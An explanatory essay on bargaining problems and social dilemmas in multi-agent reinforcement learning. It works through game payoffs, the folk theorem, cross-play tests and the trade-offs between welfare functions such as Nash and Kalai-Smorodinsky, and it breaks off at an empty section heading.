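# Bargaining problems and single-outcome social dilemmas in multi-agent learning

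## What is a mixed-motive game, and when does it have one cooperative outcome?

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a sale, for example, the buyer and seller both gain, but each wants the larger share of the gain. Mixed-motive games differ from fully cooperative games, where all players share one goal, and from zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

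Mixed-motive games arise in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Agents that each maximise their own reward may still do badly as a group, as Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*.

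Most research on cooperation between learning agents has used games with one outcome that everyone would call cooperative. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argued that these games leave out a serious difficulty. Many real situations are bargaining problems, in which several outcomes are efficient and the players disagree about which is best. Agents that learned separately may then follow different reasonable rules for choosing among those outcomes.

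### Policies, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every situation. If the past matters, or if the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the "situation" is the whole history of what the agent has observed. The two players' policies together determine how much reward each player can expect. Later rewards usually count for less, so a player's expected total is the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The payoff profile is the list of these totals, one per player.

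In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues use these payoffs in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (working draft, March 2021). If both cooperate, each gets −1. If both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player therefore gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does (0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, −2 instead of −3 against a defector). Two players who reason this way both defect and get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating.

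Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. It is also the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and both players do better with (−1, −1) than with (−2, −2). The two outcomes in which one player exploits the other are Pareto-optimal, because any change from (0, −3) leaves the exploiter worse off. An outcome can therefore be Pareto-optimal even if its payoffs are very unequal. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

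### What repetition changes

A player who will meet the same partner again has a reason to cooperate. The classic strategy for such encounters is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, and each receives −1 per round. With γ = 0.96, the discount factor used in the experiments in Stastny and colleagues' draft, each player's total discounted payoff is −1/(1 − 0.96) = −25.

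If one player switches from tit-for-tat to defecting in every round, that player gets 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a total of −48. Alternating between defection and cooperation gives about −37. No other deviation needs checking, because tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round. Tit-for-tat is therefore a best response to itself, and with these payoffs this holds for any γ of at least one half. The game must have no fixed end, because if both players know which round is the last, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round.

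*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out the general result, known as the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, any attainable payoff profile that gives each player more than the others can hold it down to is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In the proof, everyone follows an agreed pattern of play, and if one player deviates, the others switch permanently to the actions that hurt that player most. A patient player loses more from this punishment than it gains by deviating.

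This allows many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee an average of at least −2 by always defecting. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other defects only in every fourth round. Their average payoffs are −1.5 and −0.75, respectively. Both are above −2, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this unequal arrangement as an equilibrium. It is also Pareto-optimal. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

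Strictly speaking, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a range of efficient equilibria, and the players prefer different ones. Mutual cooperation stands out because it gives both players the same payoff and the largest total (−2 a round, against −2.25 in the lopsided arrangement), so someone who cares about equality and someone who cares only about the total would both choose it.

### Two equilibria and one favourite

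Even a game played only once can have more than one equilibrium. The table compares the prisoner's dilemma with two other standard games, stag hunt and chicken. The payoffs for stag hunt and chicken come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each pair is player 1's payoff.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
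|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0, −3 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Only player 2 defects | −3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, since a player who defects alone drops from 4 to 3. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player who cooperates alone drops from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random, and each expects only 2. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, with payoffs (4, 4), to every other outcome, and it is the only Pareto-optimal one.

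Fear that the other will defect can keep players from cooperating. A player who expects the other to cooperate with probability p gets 4p on average by cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) by defecting, so cooperating is better only if p is above one half. Even if they don't trust each other, both players know exactly what cooperating would require of each of them.

Chicken has a randomised equilibrium and two others, (4, 1) and (1, 4). In each of these two, one player defects and the other gives way, and both players prefer to be the one who defects. The outcome people call cooperative, (3, 3), is not an equilibrium of a single round, though repetition can sustain it. Having several equilibria therefore creates a conflict in Chicken, although it is harmless in another of these games.

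### Sequential social dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues bring all three games under one definition. Let R be the payoff to each player when both cooperate and P the payoff to each when both defect. Let S be what a cooperator gets against a defector, and T what that defector gets. The game is a social dilemma if four conditions hold:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
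3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma has two motives for defecting, greed and fear, while chicken has only greed and the stag hunt has only fear. A definition that includes all three games is wider than the one given earlier, because in the stag hunt nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator.

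Real-world cooperation usually extends over time and comes in degrees, so Leibo and colleagues applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies rather than single moves. A sequential social dilemma consists of a multi-step game, a set of policies that count as cooperation and a separate set that count as defection. To separate the two sets, the researcher picks a measurable trait, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, and sets two thresholds. Agents below the lower threshold count as cooperators, those above the higher one count as defectors, and any in between count as neither. The researcher then pairs policies from the two sets, records the long-run payoffs and enters them as R, P, S and T in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the four conditions starting from at least one state.

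This construction largely explains why researchers could write about "cooperation" without saying which cooperation they meant. R is a single number, so mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff by definition, and conditions 1 and 3 together give it the largest total in the table. Maximising the total therefore doesn't conflict with equality, so a researcher who trains agents to maximise the sum of rewards doesn't need to defend that goal against a rival one. Stastny and colleagues write that the social dilemmas in this literature have "a single salient notion" of cooperation, which makes it relatively easy for developers to choose compatible policies.

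The cooperative outcome is better described as "salient" than "unique", because the two-by-two table covers only the policies someone chose to include. A rich environment may offer several incompatible ways to cooperate, as Stastny and colleagues acknowledge in their draft. Sequential social dilemmas are still used as a testing ground, and *SocialJax* (2025) is a recent evaluation suite for them.

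### Agents that meet after training

The number of cooperative outcomes matters most when the agents have different principals. A principal is the person or organisation that trains an agent and deploys it to act on their behalf. Stastny and colleagues consider, for example, two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy those systems without coordinating first.

Experimenters imitate this with two kinds of test. In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it plays with a partner from a separate training run. With several runs, experimenters can pair each run with itself and every other run, then record the scores in a square grid, with self-play results on the diagonal and cross-play results in the other cells. The difference between the two averages shows how much the agents depend on habits they formed with their own partners.

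That difference can be large even when the players' interests agree completely. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1. But those nine levers are identical, so separate pairs settle on different ones, and strangers who pick among them at random get 1/9 on average. Strangers would do far better if they both pulled the 0.9 lever, which agents trained by ordinary self-play don't choose.

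Hu and colleagues also found this pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Agents trained by one leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other runs of that method. The researchers then trained agents whose partners saw the card colours randomly relabelled, so that arbitrary colour codes were of little use. This raised the average score with agents from other runs to 15.32.

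Two runs of one program are an easy substitute for two developers, but possibly a poor one. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained agents for a cooperative game called Yokai with 22 variants of the relabelling method and kept the 11 variants that did well enough in self-play. Partners from separate runs of the same variant averaged 4.89 points, and partners from different variants averaged 4.85, a negligible difference. The result covers only one game and one method, and all the agents shared the same reward, whereas real principals may disagree about the goal as well as use different code.

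When a social dilemma has one salient cooperative outcome, agents can still cooperate even if their principals choose quite different policies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, one principal might deploy tit-for-tat and another a harsher policy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. When these two agents meet, both cooperate in every round, and each gets −1 a round. Cooperation would break down if either agent faced a partner that opened with a defection, but the principals don't have to settle who should get more.

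Buyers and sellers have to agree on a price. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would then leave the buyer more than $1,000 worse off than not buying. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer wins unless the seller has already committed to $19,000. In another version, the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

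Stastny and colleagues compare AI developers to these bargainers because a trained system has a fixed trade-off between its principal's interests and everyone else's. Unlike Schelling's buyer, who commits deliberately in order to win, a developer may make such a commitment without noticing, by choosing what to train for.

Schelling then has the two sides bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer as soon as they sign it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs for $16,000 and the seller for $19,000 before either letter arrives, the sale fails, even though any price in between would have suited them both.

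## What makes a game a bargaining problem?

In Schelling's house sale, the buyer and seller both want a deal, but each wants a different price. Standard classifications of multi-agent games don't single out this kind of conflict. Maisonhaute and colleagues, for example, put every game that is neither fully cooperative nor fully competitive in one "mixed" class. Stastny and colleagues divide the mixed games further by whether a game has several efficient equilibria and whether the players want the same one.

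### Bach or Stravinsky

A coordination problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, in which players who aim for different equilibria end up with an inefficient outcome. Stastny and colleagues compare three examples in which two players each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice, like two friends who want to attend the same concert and must each pick Bach or Stravinsky.

| Outcome | Pure Coordination | Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
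|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose S | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Choices differ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria in all three games, because a player who switches alone gets 0. In Pure Coordination, the players can still fail to match, as strangers did in the lever game, but neither cares which option they settle on. A principal therefore loses nothing by accepting whatever convention the other side proposes.

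Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. Both versions of Bach or Stravinsky fit this definition. Player 1 prefers that both choose B and player 2 prefers that both choose S, but each would rather match the other's preferred choice than mismatch.

### What a fair coin can settle

In the symmetric version, the players can toss a coin they both see, and choose B on heads and S on tails. Each then has an expected payoff of 2.5. After heads, player 2 would have preferred tails, but switching to S alone would give that player 0 instead of 2. This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, a concept from Robert Aumann's 1974 work. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action from a chance device, and no player gains by deviating if the others follow their recommendations.

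The recommendations can also be private. In chicken, mutual cooperation gives (3, 3), a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1, and mutual defection gives (0, 0). Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than mutual defection with equal probability, and tells each player only its own recommended action. A player told to cooperate knows that the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so either action gives 2 on average and the player has no reason to disobey. A player told to defect knows that the other will cooperate, so it obeys because defecting gives 4 and cooperating gives 3. Each player expects about 2.67, more than the 2.5 expected from a coin toss between the two equilibria in which one player defects.

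The symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky is much harder without a shared signal. Its only equilibrium that treats both players alike is for each to choose their own favourite with probability 0.6. They then mismatch 52% of the time and expect 1.2 each, less than either would get by coordinating on the other's favourite. But if they play repeatedly, they can take turns. With a discount factor of 0.96, the player whose favourite comes first averages 2.51 a round and the other 2.49.

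The coin works because the payoffs are symmetric. Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, for every attainable payoff profile (a, b), the profile (b, a) is also attainable. Under an impartial standard, one that ignores which player is which, (3, 2) and (2, 3) are equally good. A fair coin between them gives (2.5, 2.5), which is at least as good under any impartial standard that doesn't reward inequality. The same argument applies to every mirrored pair, so an equal split is always among the best outcomes.

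Stastny and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that all impartial welfare functions select the coin. A rule that adds the squares of the payoffs is also impartial, but it gives (3, 2) a score of 13 and the coin 12.5. Someone who cares only about the total would be indifferent, since the total is 5 in every case. A more practical limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that one of its learning algorithms would still fail in the symmetric game without modification. Separately trained agents therefore may not find a reasonable solution even when one exists.

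In the asymmetric version, no outcome gives (1, 4), the mirror image of (4, 1). A fair coin gives (3, 1.5), which has the largest product of the two payoffs, 4.5. But always choosing B gives a larger total (5 instead of 4.5), and always choosing S leaves the worse-off player with more (2 instead of 1.5). All three standards are defensible, so people could reasonably disagree about whether to use the coin.

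Impartiality can still rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues consider a version with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 prefers (1, 11), but an impartial standard must rate (15, 10) the same as (10, 15), which gives both players more than (1, 11) does. An impartial standard that values higher payoffs for both players therefore cannot rank (1, 11) above (15, 10). This argument does not settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), because neither (4, 1) nor (1, 4) is better or worse than (2, 2) for both players.

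An outcome that loses this comparison can still be useful as part of a mixture. If the players choose (15, 10) two thirds of the time and (1, 11) one third of the time, each averages 10.33, which is more than the 10 that the worse-off player gets from (15, 10) alone. Someone who wanted to help the worse-off player would therefore use the "unreasonable" equilibrium, (1, 11), in a third of the rounds.

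### Nash's set of possible agreements

Economists had long used the term "bargaining problem" in a different sense. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described two individuals who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". He represented their situation by the payoff profiles they could agree on and the profile that results if they don't cooperate, now usually called the disagreement point. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines a bargaining problem as a compact convex set S of attainable payoff profiles in the plane and a disagreement point s in S. "Compact" means the set is bounded and includes its edges. "Convex" means that if two profiles are attainable, so is every profile on the straight line between them.

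The definition is still in use. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point when it isn't obvious what cooperating and defecting would mean. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) compares solutions on convex regions of this kind.

Nash illustrated the idea with two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each values the items differently. In Nash's solution, Bill hands over everything except the box and receives everything except the hat. By the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill also kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. If Jack kept the knife instead, they would be 6 and 7. All three trades are efficient and better for both people than no trade, but Bill and Jack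 rank them in opposite orders.

Nash justified convexity by allowing lotteries over agreements. His model therefore includes the fair coin from Bach or Stravinsky, which isn't available when the players play a game once without a shared signal.

Nash's definition can also leave out the players' moves because, as he wrote in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, the players can discuss the situation and make an agreement that they assume to be enforceable. Stastny and colleagues instead require the agreement to be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who could sign a binding contract would face a bargaining problem in Nash's sense, with (−2, −2) as the disagreement point and (−1, −1) as one of many possible agreements. Without the contract, a single round has no efficient equilibrium to bargain over.

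In a game without a contract, someone also has to choose the disagreement point. For asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, Stastny and colleagues use (0, 0), the payoffs from a mismatch. But player 1 can guarantee an average of 4/3 by choosing B a third of the time, and player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by choosing B two thirds of the time. Using those guarantees as the disagreement point would also be defensible, and would give player 1 the stronger starting position.

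### Symmetry and the units of payoff

Nash used the word "symmetric" more broadly. In his theory, a person's payoffs represent only that person's own preferences, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the situation. He therefore called a set of agreements symmetric if rescaling each person's payoffs in this way could make it symmetric in the narrower sense.

By this test, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky counts as symmetric. Halving player 1's payoffs turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (2, 1) and (1, 2), and leaves the mismatch at (0, 0). This doesn't change either player's best responses. A fair coin flip between the two coordinated outcomes now gives each player an expected payoff of 1.5, and is the solution under Nash's theory.

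The paper's main example has a serious limitation, because its conflict between maximizing the total payoff and equalizing payoffs arises only if a point for player 1 is worth the same as a point for player 2. Researchers who write the reward functions can stipulate this, and two companies that both measure success in dollars may find it natural. But principals with very different aims may have no common unit, so "the largest total" would have no clear meaning for them. They could still disagree, but they might first disagree about how to compare the payoffs.

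### A definition relative to welfare functions

In their earlier draft, Stastny and colleagues defined mixed-motive coordination problems relative to a set of welfare functions, which are rules for scoring payoff profiles and so picking one outcome as best for the group. The definition considers only welfare functions that some equilibrium maximises. A game is a mixed-motive coordination problem relative to the set if, for two of these functions, w and w′, the outcome is never Pareto-optimal when player 1 plays its part in a policy pair that maximises w and player 2 plays its part in a pair that maximises w′.

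Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is a bargaining problem if the set contains two functions, the total payoff and the smaller of the two players' payoffs. The total is largest when both players choose B, and the smaller payoff is largest when both choose S. If each player follows a different function, they therefore choose different actions. If the set contained only the total, the game would not be a bargaining problem.

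This dependence is a strength of the draft's definition, because it shows that the difficulty lies partly in what the principals might value. But the definition doesn't measure how bad the clash is. In a repeated game, one mismatch in the first round makes the outcome inefficient, even if the players match in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.96, the first round carries only 4% of the total weight.

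The table applies the three definitions to the games discussed so far. For the draft's definition, the welfare functions are again the total payoff and the smaller payoff.

| Game | Nash | Stastny and colleagues, 2021 paper | Stastny and colleagues, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | Only trivially | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Yes | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | Yes | Yes | No |
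| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft's test requires every pair of optimal plans to clash. The symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky fails this test because one plan can satisfy both standards, and two players who follow the same plan don't clash.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma as a test

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game with one cooperative outcome, yet it meets the 2021 paper's definition of a bargaining problem. By the folk theorem, its equilibria include unequal arrangements as well as mutual cooperation. In the most unequal efficient equilibria, one player always cooperates and the other defects in almost half the rounds. At exactly half, the payoffs would be −2 and −0.5, and the exploited player could do just as well by always defecting. The payoffs of the efficient equilibria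 therefore range continuously from about (−0.5, −2), through (−1, −1), to about (−2, −0.5).

The players have opposite preferences along this whole range, and they can fail to coordinate on a point in it. For example, if player 1 punishes any departure from mutual cooperation and player 2 expects to defect in every fourth round, cooperation ends at the first such defection. In *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Conley and Chakravorti (2004) describe the game as having many efficient equilibria, none better than another for both players, and so presenting a "battle of the sexes problem", the older name for the conflict in Bach or Stravinsky.

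Counting Pareto-optimal outcomes is no better at separating bargaining problems from single-outcome social dilemmas. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has three such outcomes, though none is an equilibrium, while asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has two.

Stastny and colleagues can answer that the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a symmetric bargaining problem, and that only asymmetric ones create the difficulty they care about. That answer is consistent with their taxonomy, but it implies that a game's difficulty depends on whether impartial principles agree on one efficient equilibrium, not on whether the game has several.

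In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is best for equality, for the total payoff, and for the product of the players' gains over mutual defection. That product is 1 at mutual cooperation (−1, −1) and 0 at (−0.5, −2). In their draft, Stastny and colleagues list four welfare functions from the bargaining literature, and all four are highest at mutual cooperation. A principal could still try to extort more than an equal share, but would have trouble presenting the result as a fair compromise.

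### A prisoner's dilemma without an agreed solution

Whether the principles agree depends on the payoffs, and they can disagree in a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. The following game is a made-up example, not an environment from the literature.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5 | 0 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0 | 7 |
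| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a single round, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium. But here player 2 gains more from exploiting player 1 than player 1 gains from exploiting player 2.

Now suppose the game repeats, player 1 always cooperates, and player 2 defects in a share x of the rounds. Their average payoffs are 3 − 3x and 3 + 4x. Each extra defection lowers player 1's payoff by three points and raises player 2's by four, so the sum of their averages, 6 + x, rises with x. But player 1 can guarantee an average of 1 by always defecting, so no equilibrium can have x above 2/3. The product of the players' gains over mutual defection, (2 − 3x)(2 + 4x), is largest at x = 1/12.

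| Standard | Average payoffs | Pattern of play |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 3, 3 | Both always cooperate |
| Largest product of gains over (1, 1) | 2.75, 3.33 | Player 2 defects in one round out of twelve |
| Largest total in equilibrium | Near 1, 5.67 | Player 2 defects in almost two rounds out of three |

These agreements are all efficient, and each can be justified impartially. Player 2 could argue for frequent defection because it gives a larger total, while player 1 could reply that cooperation should benefit both of them. Unlike in Bach or Stravinsky, a change of units cannot remove the asymmetry, because any scale that made the players' gains from mutual cooperation equal would leave their largest possible gains unequal.

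A small disagreement can lead to large losses here. The payoffs under equality and the largest product differ by only 0.25 for player 1 and 0.33 for player 2. But if player 1 responds to any defection by defecting forever, while player 2 follows the one-in-twelve pattern, both soon receive 1 a round after player 2's first defection. Compared with either agreement, player 1 then loses at least 1.75 a round and player 2 at least 2.

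Unequal payoffs don't always produce this conflict. If player 2 got 5.5 instead of 7 for defecting alone, the game would still be asymmetric, but all three standards would favour mutual cooperation. The conflict arises when that payoff exceeds 6, twice the payoff from mutual cooperation. Player 2 then does better by alternating between exploiting and being exploited than by always cooperating, which violates the third of Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma. Their two-by-two table has a single value for each kind of payoff, so it can't represent a game in which the condition holds for one player but not the other.

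The conflict between standards also varies in degree. An informative measure is how much of the highest attainable total the players give up by choosing the egalitarian outcome. They give up nothing in Pure Coordination or the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, 1 point out of 5 in the asymmetric version, and about 0.67 out of 6.67 in the constructed prisoner's dilemma. Stastny and colleagues instead illustrate the variation with the difference between the highest attainable total and the highest attainable value of the smaller payoff. This is a poor measure because it equals 1 even in Pure Coordination, where nobody disagrees.

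## Why do impartial principles choose different outcomes?

Impartial principles can differ on how much one player should give up for the other's benefit. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, moving from both players choosing S, with payoffs (2, 2), to both choosing B, with payoffs (4, 1), gives player 1 two more points and takes one from player 2. Someone who counts every point equally will approve of this change, but someone who gives priority to the worse-off player will not.

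### Four welfare functions

The table defines the four welfare functions that Stastny and colleagues list. V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, so V₁ − d₁ is what player 1 gains from an agreement.

| Welfare function | Which efficient agreement is best | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The one with the largest V₁ + V₂ | A point is worth the same whoever receives it |
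| Egalitarian | The one with the largest value of the smaller gain, V₁ − d₁ or V₂ − d₂ | The player who gains less has priority |
| Nash | The one with the largest (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂) | A 1% change in either player's gain matters equally |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The one at which the players' gains have the same ratio as their largest possible gains | Each player gets the same share of the best they could hope for |

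Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived the last rule from a set of four axioms that differs from Nash's. Stastny and colleagues also use another candidate in their training experiments, a function that subtracts a penalty for inequality.

Suppose the players share a lottery that selects B with probability p and S otherwise. Their expected payoffs are then 2 + 2p and 2 − p. With the mismatch payoffs (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the calculation goes as follows:

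- Utilitarian: the total is 4 + p, which is largest if they always choose B. The result is (4, 1).
- Egalitarian: the smaller payoff is 2 − p, which is largest if they always choose S. The result is (2, 2).
- Nash: the product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = 1/2. The result is (3, 1.5).
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: the best possible payoffs are 4 and 2, so player 1 should get twice as much as player 2. This happens at p = 1/2, and the result is again (3, 1.5).

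The last two rules agree here because halving player 1's payoffs makes the game symmetric, but they usually differ. *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski et al., 1993) reports an experiment that used a set of agreements constructed so that all four rules disagree. The egalitarian choice is (4.1, 4.1), the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice (6.8, 3.4), the Nash choice (8.4, 2.9) and the utilitarian choice (9.9, 2.1).

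Without a lottery or turn-taking, the players in Bach or Stravinsky can choose only B, which pays (4, 1), or S, which pays (2, 2). The Nash products are equal, at 4 each, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice depends on which player's payoff is the numerator. In Stastny and colleagues' formula, the best agreement minimizes the distance between the ratio of the players' payoffs and a target ratio. With player 1's payoff as the numerator, the target is 2 and the actual ratios are 4 for B and 1 for S, so S is closer. With player 2's payoff as the numerator, the target is 0.5 and the ratios are 0.25 and 1, so B is closer. The formula therefore treats the players alike only if some agreement meets the target exactly.

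### What each rule gives up

Three further axioms separate the four rules. A rule is scale-invariant if multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change which agreement the rule selects. Suppose player 2 measures payoffs in a unit one third the size, so that B becomes (4, 3) and S becomes (2, 6). The utilitarian choice switches from B to S, because S now has the larger total. The egalitarian choice changes from always S to B 80% of the time, which gives each player 3.6 on average. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choice is still a fair coin flip between B and S.

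Scale invariance suits principals who have no common unit for their payoffs. If they do have one, a scale-invariant rule throws that information away.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing agreements nobody chose doesn't change the result. Suppose the players may no longer select B more than half the time. A fair coin is still allowed and still gives the largest Nash product. But player 1's best possible payoff has fallen from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives player 1 only 1.5 times as much as player 2. The players then select B with probability 2/7, for payoffs of about (2.57, 1.71). One could defend independence on the grounds that the players were never going to choose the forbidden mixtures anyway, or defend the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule on the grounds that those mixtures showed how much player 1 was conceding.

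The third axiom, resource monotonicity, requires that nobody end up worse off because some payoffs have increased. Nash's rule violates it. If player 2's payoff from a match on B rises from 1 to 1.4, the largest Nash product is at (4, 1.4), and this improvement leaves player 2 with less than the 1.5 it previously got from the coin. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would choose (3.25, 1.625), and both players would gain.

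Stastny and colleagues therefore say the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is resource monotonic, but this holds only if each player's best possible payoff stays the same. Suppose the players get a third option, C, which gives (12, 0.5) if both choose it, and a match on S now gives (3, 2) instead of (2, 2). No payoff has fallen. Matching on B is no longer efficient, because choosing C one time in nine and S otherwise gives about (4, 1.83). The Kalai-Smorodinsky result is now (7.5, 1.25), which gives player 2 a quarter of a point less than before.

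Any efficient, impartial and scale-invariant rule gives this result. Dividing player 1's payoffs by six turns the matches on C and S into (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), which mirror each other. An even mixture of the two is the only efficient agreement that treats the players alike, and it gives (7.5, 1.25) in the original units. The same reasoning leads to (3, 1.5) in the game without C. Any rule that meets these three requirements therefore violates monotonicity, so no rule can satisfy all the axioms.

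| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity if best payoffs don't change | No | Usually | No | Yes |
| Monotonicity in general | No | Usually | No | No |

*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) showed that, given some other weak axioms, only egalitarian solutions are monotonic. Anyone who prioritises monotonicity and accepts those axioms must therefore equalise the players' gains from cooperating, which requires a way to compare one player's payoffs with another's.

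### The choice of disagreement point

All the rules except the utilitarian one depend on what happens without an agreement. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the candidates so far for this outcome are the mismatch payoffs, (0, 0), and the average payoffs the players can guarantee themselves, (4/3, 2/3). The game's randomised equilibrium gives the same averages, so (4/3, 2/3) is a plausible forecast of what two uncoordinated players would get.

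A third candidate is the "minimum utility point". *The Bargaining Problem Revisited* (Felsenthal and Diskin, 1982) argues that bargainers often refer to this point instead. *'Solving' the Bargaining Problem* (Schellenberg, 1990) explains that each side starts from its worst payoff among the efficient agreements that neither side finds worse than no deal. If the two sides are going to agree anyway, the threat of no agreement seems less relevant. In Bach or Stravinsky, the worst efficient payoff is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

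The last row of the table is a variation in which player 1 could earn 3 by dealing with somebody else.

| Disagreement point | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch (0, 0) | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| Guaranteed averages (4/3, 2/3) | 2.44, 1.78 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| Worst efficient agreements (2, 1) | 2.67, 1.67 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| Outside offer (3, 0) | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 3.6, 1.2 |

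The Nash choice stays the same in the first three rows only because player 1 happens to have exactly twice as much as player 2 at each disagreement point, as under the fair coin. An outside offer changes this ratio and moves the Nash choice to (4, 1). The egalitarian choice also moves there, because both players gain exactly one point. Three rules that disagreed in the original game now agree, although the payoffs from matching have not changed.

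Principals who share a welfare function can therefore still choose different disagreement points. Suppose both are egalitarians and their agents see the same random number. Player 1's principal uses the guaranteed averages as the disagreement point, so its agent chooses B two ninths of the time. Player 2's principal uses (0, 0), so its agent always chooses S. The agents mismatch whenever the first chooses B, and each player gets an average of 1.56, which is less than they would get if both agents followed either principal's plan.

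People also disagree on moral grounds about whether a better fallback should entitle a player to more. An outside offer gives player 1 bargaining power, and an agreement that ignored it might not last. But a principal who sees that power as undeserved could reasonably reject a standard of fairness that takes it into account.

### When one outcome looks unreasonable

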